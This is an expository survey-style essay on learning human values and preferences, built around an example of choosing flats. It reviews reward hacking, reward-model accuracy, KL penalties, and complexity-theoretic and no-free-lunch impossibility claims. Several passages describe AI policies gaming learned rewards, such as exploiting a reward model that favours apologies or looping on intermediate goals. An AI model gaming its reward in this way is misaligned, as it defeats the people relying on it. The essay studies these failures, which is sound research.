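An approximate answer is easy to find. The program can pick any clause that the flat fails, add both features in that clause, and repeat. Every acceptable flat needs at least one feature from each of these pairs, so the result has at most twice as many features as necessary. If the cheapest flat needs ten features at £20 each, the program might spend £400 instead of £200. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), known efficient algorithms achieve a factor of 2, and guaranteeing any factor below √2, or about £283 in this example, is NP-hard. For clauses with three features and weighted costs, *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (2026) shows that guaranteeing any factor below 1 + √2, or about £483, is NP-hard.

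Three lists are easy to search but hard to learn. Using a CNF instead makes learning easy but can make the search hard. Comparisons involved a similar tradeoff, since a pairwise predictor was easy to learn but turning it into the best ranking was NP-hard.

Some CNFs avoid this difficulty. Suppose a flat satisfies the formula exactly when it has every feature on at least one of three lists of wanted features. The program can start with a flat that has everything and remove features one at a time, as long as the flat still satisfies the formula. The features that remain are one of the lists. Each of the other lists omits some feature of this one, so the program can find them by starting again with flats that lack some of the features on the lists it has already found. But a learned CNF may match Dana's lists only on the kinds of flat in the data, and then this method can return lists that aren't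 hers.

### When clause deletion protects her

In the realisable case, clause deletion never approves a flat that Dana's rule rejects, so however hard the program searches, it can't find an approved flat that she would turn down. At worst, the program makes her pay for a feature she doesn't need or finds no flat at all.

One misclick can remove this protection. Dana's three lists are "quiet and pets", "balcony and lift", and "ground floor and garden". Suppose quiet, a balcony and the ground floor cost £200 each, and the other three features cost £50 each. The cheapest flat she would accept costs £250. She accidentally approves a flat that allows pets and has a lift and a garden, but has none of the expensive features. It violates only one of her eight clauses, "quiet or balcony or ground floor", and the algorithm deletes that clause. With enough other data, the formula is now wrong about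 only one combination of the six features, which is one flat in 64 if all combinations are equally common. But this combination costs only £150, so the program picks it every time.

The wrong concept class can do more damage. Suppose Dana has a fourth list, for furnished flats near a station. For every clause of three literals, she now accepts some flat that violates it, because three literals can't cover four separate lists. With enough varied approvals, the algorithm deletes every clause. Every flat then satisfies the formula, and the cheapest is one with no features. Dana's rejections would reveal the error, but clause deletion doesn't use them.

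### Means treated as ends

So far the predictor has been wrong about some of Dana's choices, but even a reward function that predicts all of them correctly can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. In Dana's case, these could be "settled", "viewing a flat" and "moving into a better flat". Being settled is worth 0 a week, viewings are worth −1 because she hates them, and moving in is worth 100. When the program looks for a flat, it has a 1% chance each week of finding one worth viewing. After a viewing, the program can either let her move in or arrange another viewing. After moving in, she is settled again.

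The best policy lets her move in every time and earns about 0.97 a week on average. But suppose the learned reward gives +1 for a viewing, because viewings lead to good things. Under that reward, endless viewings score 1 a week and moving in whenever possible scores 0.99, so the program keeps her viewing flats forever. Her true reward is then −1 a week, the lowest possible in this example.

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation. Let r be the true reward and V the value of each state, which includes the rewards expected to follow from it. A learned reward conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

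(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0. They prove that however small β is, the learned reward leads to the worst policy in their example if the final reward is large enough and opportunities are rare enough.

Standard reward learning can produce this mistake because it assumes that people compare short clips of behaviour by the rewards inside each clip. But Dana would prefer a clip that ends in a viewing to one that ends on her sofa because of what comes next. Marklund and colleagues show that if she thinks ahead like this when comparing single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. This reward predicts her choices perfectly, but optimising it in the three-state example leads to endless viewings. Potential-based shaping also adds a function of the state to the reward, but it subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves that state, so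 the agent gains nothing by staying.

Borja Ibarz and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2018. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key. Their learned reward gave credit for getting closer to the key, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A developer who noticed this could correct the reward for that ladder, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the agent might then get stuck on another intermediate goal. They also say that their exact definition of conflation is probably too narrow for real systems, and they have no general theorem for complex environments.

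### What the accuracy of a reward model predicts

Developers of language models run into these problems when they train a policy on a learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton with showing in 2023 that optimising an imperfect reward model too far can make results worse by a more reliable measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when a policy is trained on scores from a written list of criteria. In a medical task, the more reliable score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

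A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts results better when the model is used to pick among finished answers than when it is used to train a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. The models' accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The team also used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. In that test, reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark gave similar results. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy were built from different base models, even if the reward model scored highly.

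The bound on regret suggests one reason for the difference. Picking the best of 16 answers can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so κ is at most 16, but reinforcement learning has no such limit.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models with nearly equal accuracy, at 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark and within a point of each other on two more. The policy trained on one model kept improving and the policy trained on the other collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both cases. Across all the reward models they used to train policies, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality.

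Policies can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the reward they treated as the truth and shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order. The new reward ranked every pair of answers correctly, but policies learned from it more slowly than from reward models that were at most 66% accurate at ranking the policy's own answers. When most answers get nearly the same score, the training signal is weak. The advantage of the less accurate models may not last, because in longer runs the true reward of policies trained on them levels off sooner and can start to fall.

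Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which mistakes matter in a simplified model of this training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Underrating an answer is usually harmless unless it is one of the best, because the policy moves away from it. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help if the policy would otherwise get stuck on it. This is why the two predictors of Dana's flats had such different regret. When Shang and colleagues weighted mistakes by harm, the resulting measure usually predicted the policy's quality better than accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

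A learned reward can stay accurate when a model is optimised against it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using as the reward another model's estimate of the probability that each answer was right. They adjusted these estimates beforehand on about 1,000 labelled answers and then left them fixed. The trained model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when they trained it on the answer key, and the estimates stayed accurate throughout the 100 training steps. But when they trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the estimates were too high, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right. Mathematics also has an answer key to calibrate against, unlike most questions about what people value.

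### Checking and correcting what the program has learned

Before letting a program act on a rule, Dana might want to know whether the rule could ever approve a noisy flat without a lift. With three lists, she only has to check whether any of them allows such a flat. With a CNF formula, she has to find out whether a flat can satisfy every clause while being noisy and having no lift, which is NP-hard in general. Other questions are easier with a CNF. To check whether quiet and pets together guarantee approval, she can go through the clauses one by one, but the same check can be intractable for a rule with many lists. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares many logical forms by how compact they are and which questions they let us answer in polynomial time.

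How easily Dana can correct the rule also depends on its form. If she stops caring about pets, she can cross one word off a list. In the CNF, she would have to delete the four real clauses that mention pets, along with any extra clauses that do. If she adds a fourth list, no formula with three literals per clause can express the new rule.

A neural network is even harder to check. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy then exploited this flaw.

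Some of these flaws become visible when a reward model generates an explanation for each verdict. Lai and colleagues used another language model to check such explanations against reference ones. In one of their examples, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but its explanation cites only the reply's bullet points. Depending on the benchmark, 37% to 62% of the correct verdicts had unsound reasons in the reward model whose policy collapsed, compared with 20% to 40% in the other model. When they counted only verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned, the correlation with policy quality rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These results come from a small number of reward models, and an explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. Still, they suggest that a richer output doesn't have to be opaque if the learner must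 also generate reasons for it.

### Staying near the data

The most direct way to avoid these failures is to keep the program's choices close to the options in the data. Developers often do this by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model, as in the objective from which DPO is derived.

This gives up the chance to find options much better than any in the data. Qian and colleagues report that if the program only has to compete with the options it has sampled, being able to predict values well is equivalent to being able to choose well. But a program can often meet that standard by picking the best option it has already seen.

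A penalty may also fail to keep the program close to the original model. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which found that the usual penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 1,000 when ordinary answers score about 0. Always giving this answer incurs a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 14, but increases the reward by about 1,000. If developers make the penalty 100 times stronger, the best policy gives the bad answer only about 2% of the time. But its odds of choosing an answer over one that is really 5 points worse then rise by only about 5%, so the policy hardly improves.

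*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lets the policy move further from the original model by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers resemble the policy's current ones. This improved results in summarisation and chat. The method requires knowing how likely the original model was to give each answer, and it provides no information about what people think of answers unlike any they have compared.

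### Asking again during the search

A program could instead ask Dana about the options it finds. With the predictor that overrates ten flats, the program would correct a flat's score each time she rejected its top choice, and it would reach the flat worth 95 after at most ten rejections. For coverage functions, a program that can ask about any set regains the guarantee of 63%.

Qian and colleagues point out that new evaluations can be expensive, slow or risky. Dana can judge a listing in seconds, but she might have to live in a flat for months to find out what it is worth to her. She may also have to answer a very large number of questions if the search keeps turning up new mistakes.

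New answers don't help if the program misinterprets them. If Dana's choices reflect what she expects to happen next, but the program treats them as if they reflected only immediate rewards, asking her more of the same questions will repeat the error.

### Using the predictor only as a veto

The program could also leave the choice to Dana and use the predictor only to hide listings that it predicts she would reject. If new listings come from the same distribution as the training data, the PAC guarantee applies directly. With an error of 1%, at most one listing in a hundred is a bad flat that gets through. But if only 5% of listings get through, up to a fifth of the ones she sees could be bad. When the predictor errs in the other direction, the only harm is that she misses some good flats.

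She gives up the search itself, because a veto can save her from reading bad listings but can't find her a flat that nobody has proposed. The veto also works only while proposals are made without regard to it. If the developer looks for the cheapest flat that will pass, one wrongly deleted clause is enough to let the £150 flat through.

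## Claims that learning human behaviour or values takes too much computation

Several papers claim to prove that building a machine that behaves like a person, or shares people's values, takes too much computation. In judging these proofs, it helps to ask whether they limit the form or length of the learner's answer, whether they are about human behaviour in particular or only about some possible distribution of examples, and whether anyone has shown that the hard cases resemble anything people do or want.

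*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim, which is that creating human-level cognition is intractable and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". The argument would also cover values, because a machine that can't predict what people do any better than chance can't learn what they want by watching them.

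### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as binary strings, with s at most n bits long. In situation s, people might display only a subset B_s of all possible behaviours B. For Dana, a situation could be a listing, and the possible behaviours could be "approve" and "reject", with only one of them right for each listing.

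Ingenia's job is easier than a real engineer's. The examples contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable algorithm is certain to exist. But the method must run in polynomial time, and the finished program must fit in K bits of memory. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given K and a way to draw examples from a distribution D, find a program of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), computes an algorithm A for which

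Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Random guessing would score |B_s|/|B|. δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, each can be as small as one in a million. Ingenia would then succeed with Dana if one run in a million produced a program that judged 50.0001% of listings correctly.

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is still intractable, meaning that no polynomial-time method solves it for every K and every D unless RP = NP.

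The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a version of the one in Hirahara's theorem about finding short programs, with a single length limit k for both cases. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts every label ("perfect"), or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance ("chance"). Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would quickly tell these cases apart, which is NP-hard:

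1. Set K = k. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour.
2. Run the learning method on samples.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, the method almost certainly succeeds on at least one run. In the chance case, it can't succeed, because no program short enough to be a valid answer predicts the labels. The number of repetitions and tests is large but polynomial. With the figures above, detecting an advantage of one in a million takes about a trillion samples, which is n⁴.

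The theorem is about computing time, and the obstacle is finding a program that fits the data. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would also take an astronomical number of samples, but the formula for m gives a much smaller number of samples. Suppose the program is a neural network with ten million parameters of 32 bits each, so K is 320 million. There are at most about 2^K such programs, and with about 4.4 billion examples, any of them that fits the data will be at least 95% accurate.

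### What the length limit does

The reduction works only if every program the method may output fails in the chance case, which is true only because of the limit K.

The labels in Hirahara's instances follow odd-or-even rules, and Hirahara remarks that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule of this kind that fits. Suppose Dana approves a flat when it has an odd number of the features her rule counts. She approves a flat with a balcony and a lift, approves one with a lift and a garden, and rejects one with all three. The first and third flats differ only in the garden, and her answers differ, so her rule counts gardens. It doesn't count lifts, because she approved the flat with a lift and a garden, so it must count balconies, because she approved the one with a balcony and a lift.

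Such a rule takes about n bits to write down, so a program slightly longer than that can predict every label in both cases. If Ingenia had that much memory, a learner could find this program whether or not a shorter one existed, and step 5 would output "perfect" every time. So the instances used to prove the Ingenia theorem become easy once the learner may output a longer program. This is an inference from Hirahara's remark, which was about his own theorem, not human-like AI.

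A rule of about n bits always fits, so the chance case can arise only if K is smaller than that. In the hard instances, the whole program therefore has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. A listing with photographs might take a million bits, so a program for judging such listings would have to be shorter than that in the hard instances. The network with ten million parameters takes 320 million bits.

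Van Rooij and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that an engineer who buys more memory only replaces K with a larger K′, and that anyone who claims to be able to build human-level AI by machine learning is assuming that the method keeps working as K′ grows. This defence is fair for the theorem as they state it, because there are hard instances for every K. But the situations in the hard instances for K′ take more than about K′ bits to describe, and the situations that people face don't get longer when an engineer buys memory. Once K exceeds the length of the situations that people face, this proof gives no reason to expect that learning from them will be hard.

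The theorem could also do without the length limit K under the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. Pseudorandom functions would then exist too, and no efficient learner can learn them, however long its output may be. So it is still very likely that no efficient method can learn every efficient program from examples. The limit matters only because it lets van Rooij and colleagues prove a result of this kind from RP ≠ NP alone. It is harder to say what either version implies about people.

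### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D has two different meanings in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce D as the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one built from an NP-hard puzzle. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzles. Such a method wouldn't contradict Hirahara's theorem, so the reduction can't rule it out.

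According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but it makes AI-by-Learning the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. That problem has been well known to be intractable under standard assumptions since Valiant's work in 1984.

To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs", every step stays the same, and the conclusion is that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network to do it in 2012. Guerzhoy rejects the reply that they succeeded by luck, because the same proof would cover tasks that are certainly easy, such as telling whether the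 average brightness of an image is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard to satisfy because satisfiability is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm can solve the formula if each of its clauses has only two literals, so we have to examine the formula itself to show that it is hard.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where people's moves at least follow the rules of the game. The labels in Hirahara's instances are also structured, but nobody has found that kind of structure in human preferences. Each feature that the labelling rule counts reverses the verdict, regardless of the flat's other features. If Dana's rule worked this way and counted balconies, gardens and lifts, she would approve a flat with only a balcony, reject one with a balcony and a garden,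 and approve one with all three.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and set a low standard for success. Guerzhoy accepts that these choices make the problem easier. But requiring success on every distribution may make it far harder than learning from people, so the result isn't a lower bound on the real task.

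In 2026 *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem, published a version of this objection by Guerzhoy. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that human-like AI is infeasible, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is feasible.

### Could a different proof work?

A better proof would need a definition of the distribution of human behaviour precise enough to reduce a hard problem to it, and nobody has one. Guerzhoy considers getting round this by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ciphers. If Dana chose flats by encrypting each address with a secret key and approving those whose result was even, no efficient learner could predict her choices from examples alone, provided the cipher was secure.

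Guerzhoy replies that learning might become much easier if the data included her working. If the data left out both her working and the key, the learner would fail, but for an uninteresting reason. He adds that it's far from obvious that people follow arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly follow known ones, and a learner could have the code for those in its training data.

The low standard in AI-by-Learning creates a further problem for this kind of repair, because a learner only has to beat chance on average over all situations. If Dana used her cipher for half of the listings and her three lists for the rest, a program could guess on the first half, judge the second half correctly, and be right 75% of the time. To prove that no system does better than chance, one would have to show that nearly all behaviour is unpredictable, not just some of it.

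A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to do well on photographs because their structure suits natural images. Perhaps no learner has a bias that suits human behaviour, but Guerzhoy says that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved this.

Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that engineers who could build good models of the parts and combine them efficiently would have an efficient way to model the whole, which the theorem rules out. The inference is valid, but it has the same gap that Guerzhoy found in the original argument, since the theorem rules out only a method that works for every distribution.

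Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system that has produced creatures that use language. If P ≠ NP implies that producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He suggests that doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable.

This dilemma works only against someone who thinks that producing human-like minds is itself intractable. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have any number of easy instances, so if this instance was easy, we can't infer anything about P and NP from evolution. Evolution also had billions of years, and it didn't have to match an existing set of behaviours. Children face a problem closer to value learning, since they pick up the customs and preferences of the people around them from a few years of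 examples. But they start with human brains, so their success shows that the task is feasible for a learner with the right inductive bias, not how to build one.

### Better than chance in practice

Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that AI systems produced in practice necessarily fail to meet its low standard, and that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improve.

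A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly all the time. If situations take 100 bits to describe, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and a program that errs on 1% of them is wrong in about 10²⁸.

The claim that a model fails to beat chance is much stronger, and everyday experience with language models counts against it. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters made from 26 letters and a space, and a person would give almost none of them in reply to a question, so random guessing scores practically zero. If one in ten of a model's replies is something a person might say, the model beats chance by about ten percentage points.

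Centaur is a more careful test. Its developers further trained a language model on records of psychological experiments covering more than 60,000 people and ten million choices, and published the results in *Nature* in July 2025. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* reports that they found Centaur could predict human behaviour across 160 tasks, including decision-making. For people whose data was not used in training, it predicted choices better than most of the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

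Critics argue that Centaur may rely on statistical shortcuts instead of understanding the tasks. When they removed or changed a task's instructions, Centaur could often still predict the recorded answers, which suggests that it was partly using patterns in the data largely unrelated to the instructions.

This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of how people think, but it matters much less for the Ingenia theorem. Success in AI-by-Learning depends only on whether the output is right on new situations from the same distribution, so a learner that uses a shortcut still succeeds. Centaur is therefore good evidence that learning to predict people better than chance is feasible for this limited set of situations.

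The match with the theorem isn't exact. In many experiments, some people choose one option and some the other. If B_s contains everything people might do, it contains both options, and random guessing is right every time. Centaur's developers instead measured how much probability the model gave to each person's actual choice, which is a more sensible test of prediction. The experiments also cover only a small part of life, mostly short tasks with a few options that can be described in text. No single system can refute a theorem about how running time grows with n, but Centaur does undermine the further claim that existing systems must fail the low standard.

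The shortcuts might fail badly outside the experiments, which would matter more if a program used Centaur's predictions to choose actions for someone. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that systems with impressive performance often fail more rigorous tests, because that is an empirical observation about particular systems and doesn't depend on their theorem.

### Computing what a moral theory requires

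Jakob Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024) examines how much computation it takes to do what a moral theory requires. It considers consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes), deontology (which judges them by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which focuses on good character). Stenseke concludes that most of the problems they pose are intractable in general. For example, a consequentialist who must find the sequence of actions with the best outcome faces a planning problem at least as hard as one that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete.

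As with inverse planning, changing the form of the output doesn't help, because any procedure that always gave the theory's verdict would solve the hard problem. But that problem is to work out what the theory implies, whereas a program that learns values from people has to predict the judgements they actually make. If Dana is a consequentialist, she can't solve intractable planning problems either, so her judgements come from whatever rough reasoning she can manage.

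Stenseke argues that human moral thinking must be tractable. If so, the rule behind Dana's judgements is quick to compute, which removes one obstacle to learning it. The rule could still be hard to learn, since pseudorandom functions are quick to compute but hard to learn.

Virtue ethics depends on learning, since it holds that people become good through practice and by imitating others. In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. The proof assumes that the learner must output a network of this form. A larger network with one unit per example can always fit the same examples, provided they don't contradict one another. Fitting them this way doesn't guarantee good predictions, but it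 shows that the hardness comes from the restriction to three units. A learner of moral judgements has no particular reason to accept that restriction.

### Checking whether a policy is safe

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that once AI systems are expressive enough, verifying that a policy is safe is coNP-complete, which means it's as hard as confirming that no setting of the variables makes a Boolean formula true. It also claims that safe policies make up at most a fraction 2^(−2^m) of all policies, where m measures how expressive the system is.

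The first result is about checking an existing policy, and does not directly show how hard it is to learn one. It is also a worst-case result over all the policies that the system can express, so it depends on the form of the output. Checking Dana's rule, for example, was easy with three lists but NP-hard with a CNF formula. Developers who need to verify a policy could restrict themselves to forms that are easy to check, but the policy might then be harder to learn, as with Dana's three lists.

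The small fraction in the second result would be a serious obstacle only if developers chose policies at random. With m = 20, the fraction is about one in 10^315,653. Single lists of requirements over twenty features are almost as rare, at about one in 10^315,643 of all possible rules, yet the elimination algorithm still finds a good one quickly.

### Counting messages instead of steps

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) avoids these objections by counting communication. In Nayebi's model there are N agents, both people and machines, and M objectives, each of which is a function with values between 0 and 1. Every agent begins with its own beliefs about these functions. The agents exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives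 and some starting beliefs, any way of doing this takes a number of bits proportional to at least

M × N² × log(1/ε).

This bound holds for any form of output and any speed of computer, because even agents with unlimited computing power have to exchange the messages. In this respect it resembles the lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn submodular valuations, and it is stronger than any of the other results in this section.

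Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a smaller set of objectives. But the bound is a polynomial, so its size depends on the numbers put into it. For Dana and one program, with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, it is about 27,000 bits, or a little over three kilobytes, ignoring constants. The bound becomes enormous when N is the world's population, because N² is then about 6 × 10¹⁹.

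The factor N² also reflects the requirement that all the agents agree, including the people among themselves. A program can learn what each person wants without making people agree. If it deals with 1,000 people one at a time, applying the bound to each pair of program and person gives about 27 million bits in total, compared with about 6.6 billion for all of them to agree. Both figures are minimums for the worst-case objectives and beliefs, so either task could take more or fewer bits in practice. Nayebi hasn't shown that human values resemble the worst case. But the gap suggests that many of the bits are needed for reaching a consensus, which people find difficult even without machines.

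## Claims that behaviour or consistency rules out a value function

Other arguments against learning a value function would hold even with unlimited computing, data and communication. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's behaviour fits too many value functions, including opposite ones. Eckersley argues that no value function can respect all the ethical principles that people hold. Both arguments depend on the form the answer takes.

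### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the planner is optimal or nearly so. Without such an assumption, a program has to infer both parts from the policy alone.

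Suppose Dana chooses between a quiet flat and a noisy one, and always takes the quiet one. At least three explanations fit.

| Dana's planner | Reward for quiet | Reward for noisy | What a program should find her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the flat with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A quiet flat |
| Picks the flat with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A noisy flat |
| Picks the quiet flat whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

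The three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer can't separate them. Observing behaviour in new environments can reduce the ambiguity in a rational agent's reward, but it doesn't work here because an agent that minimises the opposite reward behaves exactly like a rational one in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

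A program can't guarantee a small loss by choosing cautiously either. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the program must choose one of the two flats for Dana. If it picks one that she values at −1 when she values the other at 1, it loses 2 points, the most possible. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point. No method does better in the worst case, because any method picks one of the flats at least half the time, and Dana may value that flat at −1 and the other at 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that any policy has a regret of at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

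### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't overcome this no-free-lunch theorem, although it usually overcomes others. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes both.

Suppose the shortest program for Dana's whole policy is a million bits long. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by applying the planner to the reward. If the instruction to do so takes 100 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits. But we can build the pair in the last row of the table by adding "whatever the rewards are" and a reward of zero to the policy. If that takes another 100 bits, this useless explanation is within 200 bits of the shortest one possible. Another degenerate pair, just as easy to build, gives a reward of 1 for whatever Dana does and 0 for anything else.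 Under this pair, as Armstrong put it in a talk, "humans are fully rational" and every decision of their lives is the best they could have made.

Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a reward from its opposite, because we can reverse any planner and reward by adding two minus signs. The true pair might be a few bits shorter than the reversed one, but only because of the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for minimising and none for maximising, the reversed pair could be shorter.

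Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of Dana has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to contain details like these. Views of what counts as irrational also differ between cultures and even change within one person over time, which suggests that the policy doesn't determine what is irrational.

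This part of the argument is weaker. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate Dana's behaviour, if her brain works by pursuing goals with a flawed planner. A similar construction would also seem to undermine physics. We could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, or put the whole list into the initial conditions, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use any combination of laws and initial conditions that gives the right ones. A program that acts for Dana uses the reward without the planner, so it matters how the explanation divides between them. The reversal argument is enough to raise this problem without the conjecture.

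Unlimited computing time does not change this result. The learner in the argument already has the entire policy and can find the shortest description of anything, which no algorithm can do. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried counting running time as part of complexity, but the pair with zero reward still does well because it runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only complex rewards, or only complex planners, also fails, because each degenerate pair has nearly all its complexity in either the planner or the reward.

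### Predicting without explaining

The ambiguity disappears if the program may output a policy or a preference predictor. All the explanations predict the same choices, so a program that only predicts what Dana will do doesn't have to pick one. In this sense the impossibility depends on the form of the output, as it did for Dana's three lists. But a CNF formula could replace the lists, at least for prediction, while a predictor of behaviour leaves out the values the program was meant to find. If Dana tends to overlook damp when she views a flat on a sunny day, an accurate predictor will choose damp flats for her on sunny days.

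The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in 2015 with what he called the easy goal inference problem. A program with unlimited computing power is given a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

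Christiano's version of the problem allows an answer in any form, so a better notation can't solve it. To do better than Dana, the program must distinguish the parts of her behaviour to keep from the parts to discard. Only a model of her mistakes can supply this distinction, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Making a model of Dana more accurate, which is the usual way to improve a model, isn't enough, because even a perfectly accurate one would only imitate her.

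Simple models of human error have worked in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and their mistakes are roughly random. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. We also can't find human values by asking what the brain is optimising, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

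### Adding assumptions about people

People do infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as a good reward or a reasonable plan. The assumption that people usually choose things they like is enough to rule out the agent that picks the lowest reward, but not enough for the program to work out how much Dana overlooks damp.

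Evidence beyond behaviour can help identify what someone values. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice plays poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think that two tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could see that she considered only the cards and called when her chance of winning was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

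Even if we know that a person is calculating her chance of winning, we are still assuming that she is trying to win. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that converts a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. A brain scan provides more constraints than behaviour does, but someone still has to supply that function.

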